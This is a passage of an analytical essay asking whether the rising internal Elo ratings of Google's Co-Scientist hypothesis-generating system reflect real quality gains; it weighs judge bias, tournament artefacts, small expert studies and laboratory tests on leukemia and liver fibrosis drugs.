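# Do rising internal tournament ratings show that an AI system's hypotheses are getting better?

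## How a hypothesis tournament produces a rating, and what the claim says

Co-Scientist is an AI system from Google that proposes scientific hypotheses. A scientist types in a research goal, such as finding an existing drug that might work against leukemia, and the system returns a ranked list of ideas with experimental plans attached. The ranking comes from a tournament in which a language model compares the ideas two at a time and picks a winner. An idea's rating rises when it wins and falls when it loses. The longer the system runs, the higher the ratings climb. Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, treat this climb as a measure of quality and conclude that more computation yields better hypotheses.

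Google released the work as a preprint in February 2025, and Nature Asia (2026) lists the journal version in *Nature* under 19 May 2026. In the company's announcement, *Accelerating scientific breakthroughs with an AI co-scientist*, Gottweis and Natarajan (2025) worded the claim a little more cautiously. They wrote that the "self-rated quality" of the results improves with time, and added in a chart caption that the rating is "not based on an independent ground truth".

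The claim combines an observation with an inference. Gottweis and colleagues divided each run into ten successive time buckets and observed that later hypotheses have higher ratings than earlier ones. The inference is that a higher-rated hypothesis is a better one. Whether that holds depends on how the rating is produced and what "better" means.

### More computation, and a model as judge

Test-time compute is the computation a trained model uses while answering, as opposed to the computation used to train it. Increasing it allows longer reasoning, more drafts and more checking per question without changing the model. The simplest method is best-of-N selection, which produces N candidates, scores them all and keeps the one with the highest score.

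Co-Scientist's procedure is more elaborate. In Google's published pseudocode, the main loop runs until the system reaches a cap on the number of hypotheses or on the number of matches per hypothesis. More computation therefore means more hypotheses and more matches between them.

Any such recipe needs a scorer. Gottweis and colleagues call expert evaluation the gold standard, but experts are slow and expensive, and a single run can involve a great many comparisons. Developers usually use a language-model judge instead, which is a language model asked to decide which of two texts is better or to give one text a score. In the Co-Scientist study, Gemini 2.0, Google's own family of models, wrote the hypotheses, reviewed them and judged them.

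### The Elo rating

Arpad Elo, a physicist and chess player, devised the rating system that carries his name. An Elo rating is a number that summarizes wins and losses in pairwise matches and predicts the chance that one entrant beats another. If A has rating Ra and B has rating Rb, the expected score of A is

Ea = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rb − Ra)/400))

In a contest without draws, the expected score is A's chance of winning. Equal ratings give A a 50% chance, and a 400-point lead gives A odds of ten to one, or about 91%.

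After the match, A's rating changes as follows:

new Ra = Ra + K × (Sa − Ea)

Here Sa is 1 if A won and 0 if A lost, and K is a constant that the tournament organizer picks. A larger K makes ratings reflect real differences sooner, but also makes them fluctuate more.

Suppose a hypothesis rated 1200 meets one rated 1400. The 200-point gap gives an exponent of 0.5, and 10 to the power 0.5 is about 3.16, so the lower-rated hypothesis has an expected score of 1/4.16, or 24%. The favourite should win 76% of the time. If the lower-rated hypothesis wins, and K is set to 32 for illustration, it gains 32 × (1 − 0.24), or about 24 points, and moves to 1224. The favourite loses the same amount and drops to 1376. If the favourite had won, it would have gained only about 8 points and the other hypothesis would have lost 8. Upsets move ratings more because they are evidence that the old ratings were wrong.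 After this upset, the favourite's expected score in a rematch falls from 76% to just over 70%.

The winner of each match gains as many points as the loser loses. If every hypothesis starts at 1200 and the same K applies to all, the average rating stays at 1200 however long the tournament lasts and however good the hypotheses are. A rating shows how a hypothesis ranks against the others in its tournament, so a 1400 in a tournament about leukemia drugs can't be compared with a 1400 in one about bacterial genetics.

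Elo also assumes that a single number can represent each entrant's strength. If a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of ratings can reproduce those preferences. Gottweis and colleagues acknowledge that Elo has limitations and cite work on this one, but still consider it a good proxy for relative ranking.

Outside readers will find it hard to confirm that Co-Scientist uses the textbook Elo rule. Google has kept the source code private, and the pseudocode has only one line for the update, an instruction to calculate new Elo ratings for both hypotheses from the outcome, with no formula or value for K. Readers therefore can't be sure how many wins a gain of 100 points represents, or how noisy the ratings are.

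### Co-Scientist's loop

A run starts from the scientist's goal. In the study's recurring example, the goal is to find a new hypothesis about the cause of amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a fatal disease of the motor neurons. The hypothesis must involve the pores through which molecules enter and leave the cell nucleus. Co-Scientist turns the goal into a short configuration. For ALS, the configuration contains a preference for a novel hypothesis with a detailed mechanism, the attributes "novelty" and "feasibility", and the constraints that the answer should be correct and novel. Co-Scientist also applies five default criteria: alignment with the goal, plausibility, novelty, testability and safety.

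A Supervisor program then hands out tasks to specialized "agents", each of which is Gemini working from a different set of prompts.

1. The Generation agent writes hypotheses. It searches the web for relevant papers and builds on them, or it simulates a discussion among experts that ends in a refined proposal.
2. The Reflection agent reviews each hypothesis. A quick review without web search discards the obvious failures, a full review checks the literature, and a deeper one breaks the hypothesis into its assumptions and examines them separately.
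3. The Ranking agent enters the reviewed hypotheses in the tournament at 1200 points and runs the matches. Top-ranked hypotheses meet in a simulated scientific debate of several turns. Lower-ranked ones get a single-turn comparison, which is cheaper.
4. The Evolution agent takes the leaders (the top five, in the pseudocode) and writes new hypotheses from them by combining, simplifying or filling gaps, or by deliberately heading somewhere else. It never overwrites a parent. The offspring go through review and enter the tournament as newcomers.
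5. The Meta-review agent goes through the reviews and the debate transcripts and summarizes the patterns that recur. The system appends this summary to every agent's prompts in the next iteration.

The Proximity agent measures how similar the hypotheses are, and the Ranking agent uses this to choose matches. According to the paper's Methods, the Ranking agent favours matches between hypotheses with similar content and gives priority to newer and top-ranked ones. The pseudocode differs slightly, favouring new hypotheses or pairs with similar *ratings*. Either way, some hypotheses are presumably in far more matches than others. The Elo formula adjusts for the rating gap between opponents, but a hypothesis that has been in very few matches is still rated near 1200 only because it started there.

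In the ALS example, the meta-review summary calls for future ideas to name specific proteins, define the type of cellular stress involved, explain why motor neurons in particular should suffer, and, when in doubt, "err on the side of testability". Much of this is good advice. It also gives hypotheses written in later rounds something like an examiners' report on the earlier ones, drawn partly from the same debates that set the ratings. Gottweis and colleagues write that the Generation agent uses this feedback selectively, to avoid over-fitting to the critiques, though they do not describe how the selection works.

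Ratings also steer the run more directly, by determining which hypotheses are used to produce new ones. In the pseudocode, the Supervisor calls the Evolution agent once quality "has stopped improving", and a comment beside that line identifies stable scores as the sign of this. The Supervisor also tracks which methods work best, such as generating new hypotheses or evolving existing ones, and shifts computation accordingly.

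In their supplement, Gottweis and colleagues describe the Elo rating as "a key metric that guides the self-improvement feedback loops". Given the steps above, that seems more informative than the description they stress, that the rating is "not the direct optimization target". The latter is right in a narrow sense, since nobody trains Gemini's weights to raise the rating.

In a closed loop, the judge's verdicts steer what the system generates next, and no outside result enters. Co-Scientist is close to a closed loop, but it does take in some outside information. It finds published papers through web search, specialized models such as the protein-structure predictor AlphaFold can supply feedback, and a scientist can contribute reviews or hypotheses. However, no step in the loop tests a new hypothesis in a laboratory and feeds the result back.

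### Who decides a match

In chess, the rules decide who won. Any spectator can verify a checkmate, and a player cannot change the result by writing well about the position. An Elo rating in chess therefore predicts what people want to know, which is who will win.

Because two hypotheses about ALS cannot play each other, Gemini decides the match by writing a conversation among imaginary experts that ends with "better idea: 1" or "better idea: 2". An internal rating is an Elo rating that the system computes from matches judged by its own language model. It predicts how the judge will decide the next match, and it measures the quality of the hypotheses only so far as the judge prefers better ones. For example, a judge that always preferred the longer text would produce consistent ratings, but they would rank the hypotheses by length.

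The internal rating is thus a proxy for the quality of the hypotheses. Testing how good a proxy it is requires an external measure, one that neither the system nor its judge produced, such as a known answer, a blinded expert's verdict, or an experimental result. If the internal rating rises and no external measure rises with it, the result is score inflation.

Using one family of models for every role makes some mistakes hard to catch. Gottweis and colleagues give the example of a drug candidate for ALS that cannot cross from the blood into the brain. They suggest that perhaps 90% of reviews would catch the problem, and the meta-review then makes sure that all future reviews look for it. This is a sensible way to correct occasional oversights, but it does nothing when Gemini is consistently wrong about a drug. In that case, the Generation agent proposes the drug, the reviews approve it, the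 debate favors it, and the meta-review has no complaint to pass on. A shared error is a mistake that the generator and judge both make, so comparing their verdicts does not reveal it.

### Four meanings of "better"

Even a flawless judge would need to know what to judge, and "better hypothesis" can mean at least four things.

"Better" can mean *more likely to be true*. This is the easiest meaning to check when the answer is already known. Researchers can then evaluate a judge's scores by their AUC, which is the chance that a random correct item scores higher than a random incorrect one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. For an open scientific question, researchers have to wait for experiments to check whether a hypothesis is true.

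"Better" can also mean *more novel*, which often conflicts with being correct. A system that aimed only at truth would often repeat what textbooks already say about ALS, because that is the safest way to be right.

"Better" can mean *more testable*, in the sense that some feasible experiment would come out differently if the hypothesis were false. Plenty of highly testable hypotheses turned out to be false when people tested them.

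Finally, it can mean *more worth pursuing*, which is what researchers with one free bench and a year's funding want to know. This depends on all of the above, plus the cost of the experiment and the value of a positive result. A hypothesis with a 5% chance of explaining ALS may well be a better use of the year than one with a 90% chance of settling a detail.

Google's published prompts show which of these four meanings the judge is meant to consider. The criteria in the debate prompt are potential for correctness, utility and practical applicability, sufficient detail and specificity, novelty, and "desirability for implementation". Truth and novelty are covered explicitly. Utility and desirability come close to whether a hypothesis is worth pursuing, as does the stipulation that "only one can be implemented". Detail fits none of the four meanings, since it is mostly a property of the write-up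 and a false hypothesis can be as detailed as a true one.

Testability is missing from the list, although the paper's Methods describe the debates as focusing on "novelty, correctness, and testability". It can still be included through a slot in the prompt that the system fills with criteria for the particular research goal. The single-turn prompt, which is used for lower-ranked matches, names no fixed criteria and relies entirely on such slots. The standard can therefore vary between research goals, and within a single tournament the top-ranked hypotheses are judged under somewhat different instructions from the rest.

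Neither prompt assigns weights. The judge also receives the Reflection agent's review of each hypothesis (the single-turn prompt tells it to ignore any numerical scores in the review), and it outputs a 1 or a 2. The published ALS debate gives some idea of how the trade-offs are made. One of the simulated experts grants that Idea 2 is more "outside the box" but calls it high-risk and high-reward, and prefers Idea 1 because the experiments are standard and the antibodies are commercially available. Idea 1 wins, and a human panel might reasonably have reached the same verdict. But Idea 1 gained points largely for being easier to test, and nobody can tell from its rating which points were for that and which were for being true.

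## The rising curves in Google's Co-Scientist study

Gottweis and colleagues base their claim about computation on two sets of curves. The first shows how Co-Scientist's internal ratings change during runs on 203 research goals. The second shows this for 15 goals set by biomedical experts and includes competitors from outside the system. Co-Scientist's own judge assigns the ratings in both sets.

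### The 203 research goals

The larger analysis covers 203 distinct research goals entered into Co-Scientist up to 3 February 2025. Most were in biomedicine, and some were in other fields such as mathematics and physics. Each goal had its own tournament. Gottweis and colleagues sorted the hypotheses for each goal by when the system produced them, with the earliest tenth in time bucket 1 and the latest tenth in time bucket 10. For each bucket, they recorded the highest rating of any hypothesis and the average rating of the top ten. They then averaged each measure over the 203 goals, which gave two curves of ten points each.

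The curves for the best rating and the top-ten average both rise. Gottweis and colleagues call the difference between early and late results a "significant quality enhancement" but give no values for it in the text, so readers have to estimate it from the charts. The axis labels run from 1300 to 1600 for the best rating and from 1200 to 1600 for the top-ten average, so each rise is a few hundred points at most. Under the standard Elo formula, a 300-point lead means winning about 85% of matches, so a rise of that size would reflect a strong preference by the judge.

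The horizontal axis shows the bucket number, not hours, tokens or dollars. A run of 100 hypotheses and a run of 1,000 are both divided into ten buckets, so bucket 10 of the short run may well have used less computation than bucket 2 of the long one. The curves therefore show how ratings change during a run, but not how many points ratings gain when computation doubles, which is what people usually want from a scaling curve.

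### The 15 expert-set goals

Seven biomedical experts set the 15 goals, choosing challenging problems in their own fields. All seven had doctorates and worked as postdoctoral researchers or faculty. They also wrote a "best guess" at the solution to each problem. Gottweis and colleagues entered these guesses in the tournaments alongside Co-Scientist's hypotheses and answers from five models that were current in early 2025: Gemini 2.0 Pro Experimental, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking Experimental, OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini-high, and DeepSeek's R1.

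Co-Scientist's ratings again rose from bucket to bucket, and its entries overtook the experts' guesses and all five models. Gottweis and colleagues don't state the size of this rise in the text either, and the axes are labeled from 1200 to 1700. They note that o3-mini-high and R1 were competitive while using far less computation. So even on Co-Scientist's own scale, newer models could get good ratings without a long run.

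The outside entries make this result more informative than the 203-goal curves in one respect. An expert's guess stays the same throughout the run, so if early Co-Scientist entries rate below it and late ones above it, the judge's preference has shifted relative to a fixed text. A general bias toward Gemini's prose can't fully explain the result, because two of the models Co-Scientist beat were Gemini models.

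However, the comparison favored Co-Scientist, because the curve for the best rating uses the highest-rated of all its hypotheses in a bucket, and the highest of many noisy ratings is high even when the hypotheses are equally good. With K = 32, the illustrative value used earlier, a match between equals moves each rating 16 points up or down by chance, while the formula pulls ratings back toward the average. The two effects balance at a standard deviation of about 50 points. If an expert's guess and 20 Co-Scientist hypotheses were all equally good, the best-rated of the 20 would on average be about 93 points above the guess.

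Gottweis and Natarajan summarized the result as Co-Scientist surpassing "unassisted human experts". The word "unassisted" is important because the experts supplied a best guess, whereas Co-Scientist's entries went through literature searches, reviews and repeated rewriting. The comparison can't show how the same experts would have done with more time and access to the literature.

Gottweis and colleagues also had Co-Scientist refine the experts' guesses. The ratings of the refined guesses at first climbed much like those of Co-Scientist's own ideas, and later rose higher. Gottweis and colleagues call this finding preliminary and say it needs further validation.

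The refined guesses are some evidence that the curves don't rise only because Co-Scientist adds polish. If the judge scored hypotheses on that polish alone, the refined guesses and Co-Scientist's own ideas should have ended up with similar ratings, since both were polished. The gap suggests that the refined guesses kept something from the experts' ideas that the judge scored highly. But there are other possible explanations. The same experts wrote the goals and the guesses, so the guesses may fit the goals unusually well. A hypothesis that begins as an expert's finished guess may also have a head start. And with only 15 goals, some of the gap could be noise.

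### No saturation, and no ground truth

Gottweis and colleagues report "no evidence of performance saturation" on the 15 goals, and take this to suggest that more computation could keep improving the results. They repeat in the captions that the rating is not based on any independent ground truth. In the caption for the comparison with experts, they add that the rating may favour attributes that do not match scientists' preferences, quality or accuracy. This warning is hard to reconcile with the phrase "quality enhancement" in the main text, because a rise in the rating may come from those attributes.

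The lack of a plateau indicates that the judge was still rating new hypotheses above slightly older ones, since otherwise the last few buckets would have levelled off. But unlike a benchmark score, which saturates because it cannot exceed 100%, an internal rating has no ceiling. It can keep rising for as long as the judge rates newer entries higher, for whatever reason. The finding is also limited to runs of the length that Gottweis and colleagues analysed.

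### What a rise can show

Since the average rating stays at 1200 when K is the same for all hypotheses, the leaders can gain points only if others lose them. Suppose a run produces 200 hypotheses, 20 in each bucket, and the top ten in the last bucket average 1500. Those ten have gained 3,000 points in total, so the other 190 have lost 3,000, or about 16 each. A loss that small would be hard to notice, and the charts would not show it anyway because they plot only the leaders.

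The ratings therefore contain no information about the general quality of the hypotheses. If someone improved every hypothesis in a run equally, no rating would need to change. The top hypothesis in a run could also be rated 1500 even if an expert would reject every idea in that run.

(If Co-Scientist gives newcomers a larger K, as many chess organizations do, a newcomer's win adds more points than its opponent loses, and the average can drift upwards.)

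If no artefact produced it, a rise shows that the judge tends to pick the leading late entries over the leading early ones. If Co-Scientist drew hypotheses repeatedly from the same source, as in best-of-N selection, the tenth bucket would look much like the first and the curves would be flat. A rise therefore means that the feedback in the loop is changing the texts in ways that make the judge more likely to pick them.

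The top-ten average can rise without the system producing any new ideas. Suppose the first bucket contains 20 hypotheses, and the judge's assessments of their strength have a standard deviation of 100 points. The ten strongest will average about 77 points above the bucket's mean. Now suppose the Evolution agent rewords each of the top five four times, and the judge considers each copy exactly as good as its original. The ten strongest copies will average about 154 points above the first bucket's mean. The top-ten curve rises by 77 points, although the copies only repeat earlier ideas. The curve for the best rating is less vulnerable to this, because the best copy is only as strong as the best original.

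The curves also don't measure one likely benefit of a longer run. Extra matches make the ranking less noisy, so the top-ranked hypothesis is more likely to be the judge's true first choice. This helps the user even if late hypotheses are no better than early ones, but the curves would then stay flat.

### A 100-point gap from length alone

Now suppose that later hypotheses are no better than earlier ones, merely longer, and that the judge picks the longer text 64% of the time. The Elo formula converts this win rate into a rating gap:

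gap = 400 × log10(0.64 / 0.36) ≈ 100 points

If half of the hypotheses were long and half short, the long ones would settle around 1250 and the short ones around 1150. A chart of these ratings would show a clear improvement over time, even though the quality of the science had not changed.

A much weaker bias is enough if it builds up gradually. If the texts get slightly longer from each bucket to the next, and the judge picks the longer one 55% of the time, each bucket gains about 35 points over the one before. Over the nine steps from the first bucket to the tenth, that comes to about 314 points if the effects add up as the Elo model assumes, and entries in the last bucket would beat those in the first 86% of the time. Yet anyone who read a few matches between neighbouring buckets would probably see nothing wrong, since 55% is close to a coin toss.

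Length is only an example, but a plausible one here. In some reviews, the Reflection agent looks for published observations that a hypothesis would explain, and appends the favourable ones to the text. The Evolution agent adds detail to fill gaps in the reasoning. Some of this extra material presumably makes the hypotheses better. The Evolution agent can also simplify hypotheses, which should make some of them shorter. Counting the words in each bucket would show whether late hypotheses are longer, but not whether length affects the judge's decisions.

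A real improvement would produce the same curve. If later hypotheses were better, and the judge preferred them for that reason 64% of the time, the rating gap would also be 100 points. Distinguishing the two cases requires an external measure of quality.

### Artefacts of bucketing and matchmaking

The curves may not accurately reflect the judge's preferences, as the argument so far has assumed they do, because the ratings are also affected by how Gottweis and colleagues built the buckets and how Co-Scientist arranges its matches. Some of these effects would exaggerate the rise, and others would hide part of it.

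The buckets may not be equal in size. Gottweis and colleagues write that each holds a tenth of the results, but also that each covers a tenth of the total generation time. Both can be true only if the system produces hypotheses at a steady rate. If the buckets cover equal time, some may contain many more hypotheses than others, and a bucket with more hypotheses tends to have a higher maximum rating. The table shows this effect for hypotheses of identical quality whose ratings scatter around 1200 with a standard deviation of 50.

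| Hypotheses in the bucket | Expected best rating | Expected top-ten average |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1277 | 1200 |
| 20 | 1293 | 1238 |
| 50 | 1312 | 1268 |
| 100 | 1325 | 1286 |

Going from 10 hypotheses to 50 adds 35 points to the best rating and 68 to the top-ten average, with no change in quality. This would raise the curves if late buckets were fuller, perhaps because the Evolution agent had by then joined the Generation agent in writing hypotheses. It would lower them if late buckets were emptier, perhaps because a larger pool takes up more computation in matches. With equal numbers in every bucket, the effect vanishes. (A run also needs at least 100 hypotheses before all ten buckets can contain ten.)

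The curves also depend on when the ratings were read. Gottweis and colleagues write that they measured ratings "over the course of the tournament", which leaves unclear whether they used the ratings at the end of the run. If they did, the hypotheses in the last bucket had the least time to play matches and were still fairly close to 1200. With K at 32, a hypothesis needs about 19 straight wins over equally rated opponents to get from 1200 to 1500, and one written just before the end would not have had time for that many. This would lower the right-hand end of the curves, so the judge's preference for late entries could be stronger than the charts suggest. The Ranking agent partly offsets this by giving new hypotheses priority.

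If each bucket's ratings were recorded when that bucket closed, the bias probably goes the other way and raises the later part of the curves. Hypotheses in the first bucket could only meet other newcomers near 1200, where a win earns about 16 points. Later newcomers can meet established leaders, and such matches should be common because the Ranking agent prioritizes both new and top-ranked hypotheses. Some leaders have high ratings because they were lucky. If a newcomer at 1200 is exactly as good as a lucky leader at 1400, it wins half of their matches, but the rating formula expects it to win only 24%. The newcomer therefore gains about 8 points per match on average, even though it is no better than the leader.

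Starting every new hypothesis at 1200 also underrates the strong ones, a problem chess organizers know from fast-improving juniors. The offspring of a leading hypothesis may be as strong as a 1400, by the judge's standards, from the moment it enters. An older hypothesis rated 1400 that loses to it drops 24 points, but would drop only 16 if the newcomer were rated accurately. Older hypotheses therefore lose too many points to strong newcomers, which lowers the ratings in the early buckets and makes the curves steeper. Further matches gradually correct this, if there are enough of them.

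Matching hypotheses with similar content tends to flatten the curves. New hypotheses resemble the ones they were derived from, so strong late entries often face other strong entries and win points from each other. In the extreme case, a group of hypotheses that are compared only with each other keeps an average rating of 1200, however good they are. The same mechanism can inflate the top rating in a group of weak newcomers, because the best of them gains points it could not have won against hypotheses outside the group.

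Language models that compare two texts often favour the one in a particular position, either first or second. Gottweis and colleagues say that the multi-turn debates between top-ranked hypotheses reduce this bias, but new hypotheses start at a rating of 1200, so many of their matches are presumably single-turn comparisons. The bias would help newer hypotheses if the program usually put them in the favoured position, and hurt them if it usually put them in the other. Randomising the order would remove this effect.

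Individual ratings cannot be compared across goals, but every tournament has the same mean rating, so the rise from the first bucket to the last is meaningful within each goal and can be averaged across goals. However, tournaments differ in length. When a tournament has few matches per hypothesis, all its ratings stay near 1200, and its nearly flat curve pulls the average down. The pooled curve therefore probably gets most of its shape from long tournaments but understates their rise. An average rise of 200 points could mean that every goal rose by 200, or that half of them rose by 400 and the rest did not rise at all. The difference matters to a scientist deciding how long to run the system on a single problem.

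## What experts and laboratory tests add

Gottweis and colleagues also collected several external measures of quality. Biomedical experts ranked Co-Scientist's answers against those of other models, oncologists rated its proposals for new uses of existing drugs, and laboratories tested some of its hypotheses on cells. Most of the results are encouraging for potential users, but they are less useful for deciding whether Co-Scientist's internal ratings track quality, mainly because laboratories only tested hypotheses from the top of the ranking.

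### The 11-goal expert study

The experts who had set the 15 research goals assessed answers to 11 of them. For each goal, they read proposals from Co-Scientist, OpenAI's o1, Gemini 2.0 Pro Experimental and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking Experimental, without knowing which system had written which. They ranked the four proposals from 1 (most preferred) to 4 and scored each for novelty and impact from 1 to 5. A proposal earned a high novelty score if, as far as the expert knew, nobody had published it in any form. It earned a high impact score if it addressed an important open question and could advance understanding or lead to applications. Neither score measured whether the hypothesis was likely to be true.

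Co-Scientist had the best average on all three measures, with a rank of 2.36, a novelty score of 3.64 and an impact score of 3.09. Gottweis and colleagues write that the experts' preferences appear to match the internal ratings.

However, Co-Scientist's average rank is very close to what guessing would produce. An expert who ranked four proposals at random would put Co-Scientist in each position equally often, for an average of 2.5. A single random rank has a standard deviation of √((4² − 1)/12), or about 1.12, so the average over 11 goals has a standard error of 1.12/√11, or about 0.34. Co-Scientist's average is 0.14 better than 2.5, which is about 0.4 standard errors. Random ranking would give Co-Scientist an average at least this good about 39% of the time.

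The same average rank, 2.36 over 11 goals, can be converted into wins and losses if each goal has one complete ranking with no ties. The ranks then add up to 26. A system that beats all three rivals ranks 1, and each loss adds 1 to its rank, so Co-Scientist lost 15 of its 33 pairwise comparisons and won 18. Under the Elo formula, that is a lead of 400 × log10(18/15), or about 32 points. With so few goals, the 95% range runs from roughly 130 points behind the other systems to 200 points ahead. A true lead of 200 points would give an average rank of about 1.7.

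Gottweis and colleagues show the other systems' ranks only in a chart, but Co-Scientist's total limits what they can be. The four ranks for each goal add up to 10, so the total over 11 goals is 110. Co-Scientist's ranks add up to 26, which leaves 84 for the other three systems. If all three did worse than Co-Scientist, their average ranks must lie between 2.45 and 2.73. The average ranks of four equally good systems would usually differ by more than this through luck alone, and the luckiest system would average about 2.1.

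Co-Scientist may still be better than its rivals. A study of 11 goals can detect only a large advantage, since Co-Scientist's average rank would have to be below about 1.84 to differ clearly from chance. If the true advantage is as small as the observed one, establishing it would take around 260 goals. Gottweis and colleagues acknowledge that their evaluations are small and that reliable conclusions need further studies.

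The error bars in their chart could give a different impression because the rating curves have 95% confidence intervals, while the expert results have "probable errors", which by convention cover the true value only half the time. A 95% interval for the expert results would be nearly three times as wide.

The expert comparison left out o3-mini-high and R1, the two models that did well on the internal rating with much less computation. It also left out the experts' own best guesses, so it provides no outside support for the claim that Co-Scientist surpassed them. The experts compared systems with one another. A direct check of the internal rating would have required them to compare Co-Scientist hypotheses with different ratings, such as a 1300 and a 1500 from the same tournament.

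A chart caption describes the assessors as independent, but they had set the goals themselves. They knew the problems well, but each had also written a best guess and may have preferred proposals that resembled it. Blinding hides a system's name but not its style, so the experts and the model judge could both be biased toward detailed write-ups.

### Four language models as judges

Gottweis and colleagues also used four language models to rank the systems' answers to all 15 goals, and all four preferred Co-Scientist. Two of the models were from OpenAI (o3-mini and o1-preview) and two were from Google (Gemini 2.0 Pro Experimental and a later version of Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking Experimental).

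This is further evidence that the internal ratings don't simply reflect a bias toward Gemini's writing, since the OpenAI judges had no such reason to favor Co-Scientist.

But the agreement of four language models is weaker evidence than it looks. Developers train them on similar text and teach them to give answers that people rate highly, so they may well all favor long, specific and well-organized proposals. Asking more models of the same kind reduces random noise in the verdict but does not correct an error they share.

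The model judges were unanimous, while the experts had at most a slight preference. Score inflation would produce this pattern, but so would a real advantage that 11 expert rankings were too few to reveal. The published numbers are not enough to tell which it was.

### Oncologists' ratings of drug proposals

Gottweis and colleagues tested Co-Scientist on drug repurposing, which means finding a new disease that an existing drug can treat. They gave it a list of 2,300 approved drugs and 34 types of cancer, which makes 78,200 possible pairs. Oncologists rated 78 of the resulting proposals, which Co-Scientist had written up in the style of a grant application. A clinician had already removed weak proposals.

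Gottweis and colleagues describe the feedback as positive, and it encouraged them to go on to laboratory tests. Removing weak proposals first was a sensible way to save the oncologists' time, but it means that the oncologists rated the joint work of Co-Scientist and a clinician, and a reader can't tell how good the average unfiltered proposal was. If the oncologists had also rated the discarded proposals, without knowing which ones the clinician had rejected, Gottweis and colleagues could have checked whether the internal ratings predicted the oncologists' scores over the full range of quality.

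### Leukemia drugs

The laboratory tests focused on acute myeloid leukemia (AML), an aggressive blood cancer. Gottweis and colleagues gave expert oncologists 30 top-ranked drug candidates. The oncologists picked five, favoring drugs that act on several disease processes and already had some mechanistic evidence behind them. Researchers then measured how well each drug inhibited the growth of cancer cells in a dish.

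Three of the five drugs worked (binimetinib, pacritinib and cerivastatin), while pravastatin and dimethyl fumarate did not. Cerivastatin and pravastatin had different results even though both are statins that were highly ranked and chosen by experts.

Binimetinib, already used to treat melanoma, gave the most impressive results. Its IC50, the concentration that halves cell growth, was as low as 2 nanomolar in the AML cell lines other than NOMO-1, and much higher in TK6, a non-leukemic control line. But binimetinib had already shown limited efficacy on its own in a phase II AML trial, in patients with a particular mutation whose disease had resisted earlier treatment. Co-Scientist instead proposed giving it to patients who had not yet had any treatment, but the cell experiments could not test that part of the idea. Gottweis and colleagues describe their experiments as a first check and no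 substitute for preclinical and clinical testing.

In a second round, Gottweis and colleagues asked Co-Scientist for drugs that nobody had repurposed for AML and that had no preclinical evidence of working against it. This time the system received no expert feedback and no scores from DepMap, a database of the genes on which cancer cells depend. The researchers describe this as a test of what Co-Scientist can propose "without oversight", though experts still reviewed the list and chose three candidates for laboratory testing: nanvuranlat, KIRA6 and leflunomide.

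Only KIRA6 had a clear effect. It blocks a protein called IRE1α, which other researchers had already explored as a target in AML, though not with this drug. Co-Scientist noted this in its own review and rated the hypothesis as moderately novel, which seems fair. How good the result is depends on the cell line:

| Cell line | IC50 of KIRA6 | Sensitivity relative to the TK6 control |
|---|---|---|
| KG-1a (AML) | 10 nM | 18 times higher |
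| NOMO-1 (AML) | 144 nM | 1.25 times higher |
| TK6 (control) | 180 nM | – |
| HL-60 (AML) | 870 nM | 4.8 times lower |
| MOLM-13 (AML) | 1,750 nM | 9.7 times lower |

In two of the four AML lines, a dose of KIRA6 that halved the cancer cells' growth would slow the control cells' growth even more. Gottweis and colleagues emphasize the 18-fold difference in KG-1a and suggest that the drug may work best against primitive, stem-like leukemia cells, which is possible. Nanvuranlat and leflunomide had little effect on MOLM-13 cells, but KIRA6 was also weakest in that line, so this result alone doesn't rule out an effect of the other two drugs on other lines.

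Finally, the laboratory tested seven drug combinations that Co-Scientist had proposed, looking for synergy, an effect stronger than the drugs' separate effects would predict. The combinations were mostly synergistic in MOLM-13 cells. In KG-1a cells, some were synergistic and others antagonistic, meaning the drugs weakened each other. The same proposal could therefore look right or wrong depending on the cells used.

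Counting single drugs only, four of eight were active, which is a respectable yield for an inexpensive procedure. But eight drugs are too few to estimate a success rate. Three successes in five are compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 15% and 95%, and one in three with almost any rate. One of the paper's captions also misleadingly states that "all hypotheses generated by Co-Scientist were subsequently verified". Several hypotheses failed, so "verified" can only mean that laboratories tested the ones they had selected.

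### Liver fibrosis, with a human competitor

Only the liver study, among the laboratory tests, compared a scientist's own choices with Co-Scientist's. Liver fibrosis is scar tissue that builds up after long-term damage. Guan, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *AI‐Assisted Drug Re‐Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis*, asked Co-Scientist how epigenomic changes, which alter gene activity but not the DNA sequence, might contribute to it. Co-Scientist suggested blocking three kinds of protein: histone deacetylases (HDACs), DNMT1 and BRD4. Gary Peltz of Stanford, one of the researchers, reviewed the literature and chose two more targets, EZH2 and SMARCA2/4.

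The team grew miniature livers from human stem cells, triggered fibrosis with a signaling protein, and added drugs against the targets. An HDAC inhibitor and all three BRD4 inhibitors blocked the fibrosis without poisoning the cells. The DNMT1 inhibitor didn't block it and was toxic. Neither of Peltz's choices reduced fibrosis.

Two of Co-Scientist's three targets worked, and neither of Peltz's two did. Guan and colleagues imaged more than 16,000 of the miniature livers, so each drug's effect in this model is fairly well established. But the comparison between Co-Scientist and Peltz rests on only five targets. If two of the five were always going to work, and the five were split at random into a group of three and a group of two, both successes would land in the group of three 30% of the time. Peltz is also only one scientist, and these two choices may have been worse than his usual ones.

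Experts also disagree about how new the successful ideas were. Kowatek's *Can Google’s new research assistant AI give scientists ‘superpowers’?*, a repost of a *New Scientist* article, quotes Steven O'Reilly of the biotech company Alcyomics, who pointed out that researchers had already studied the drugs for this purpose and said, "There is nothing new here." Peltz replied, in effect, that his own two targets had more evidence behind them and still failed.

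Both can be right. If O'Reilly is correct, the result is weak evidence of novelty, but picking promising ideas out of a large literature is still useful, and Peltz's experience suggests that following the weight of published evidence isn't always enough. The result does support the claim that Co-Scientist's leading hypotheses can be true. Truth and novelty are different senses of "better", and a judge could be good at assessing one but poor at assessing the other.

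### A known answer in bacterial genetics

José Penadés and his team at Imperial College London tested Co-Scientist on a question whose answer they already knew. They study pieces of DNA that move between bacteria inside viruses called phages. A phage has a shell that holds DNA and a tail that attaches to a bacterium and injects the DNA. Some of the pieces the team studies, known as cf-PICIs, make their own shells. They turn up in many species of bacteria, which was puzzling because any one phage can infect only a narrow range. In experiments it had not yet published, Penadés's team had found that this happens because the shells attach to tails from different phages.

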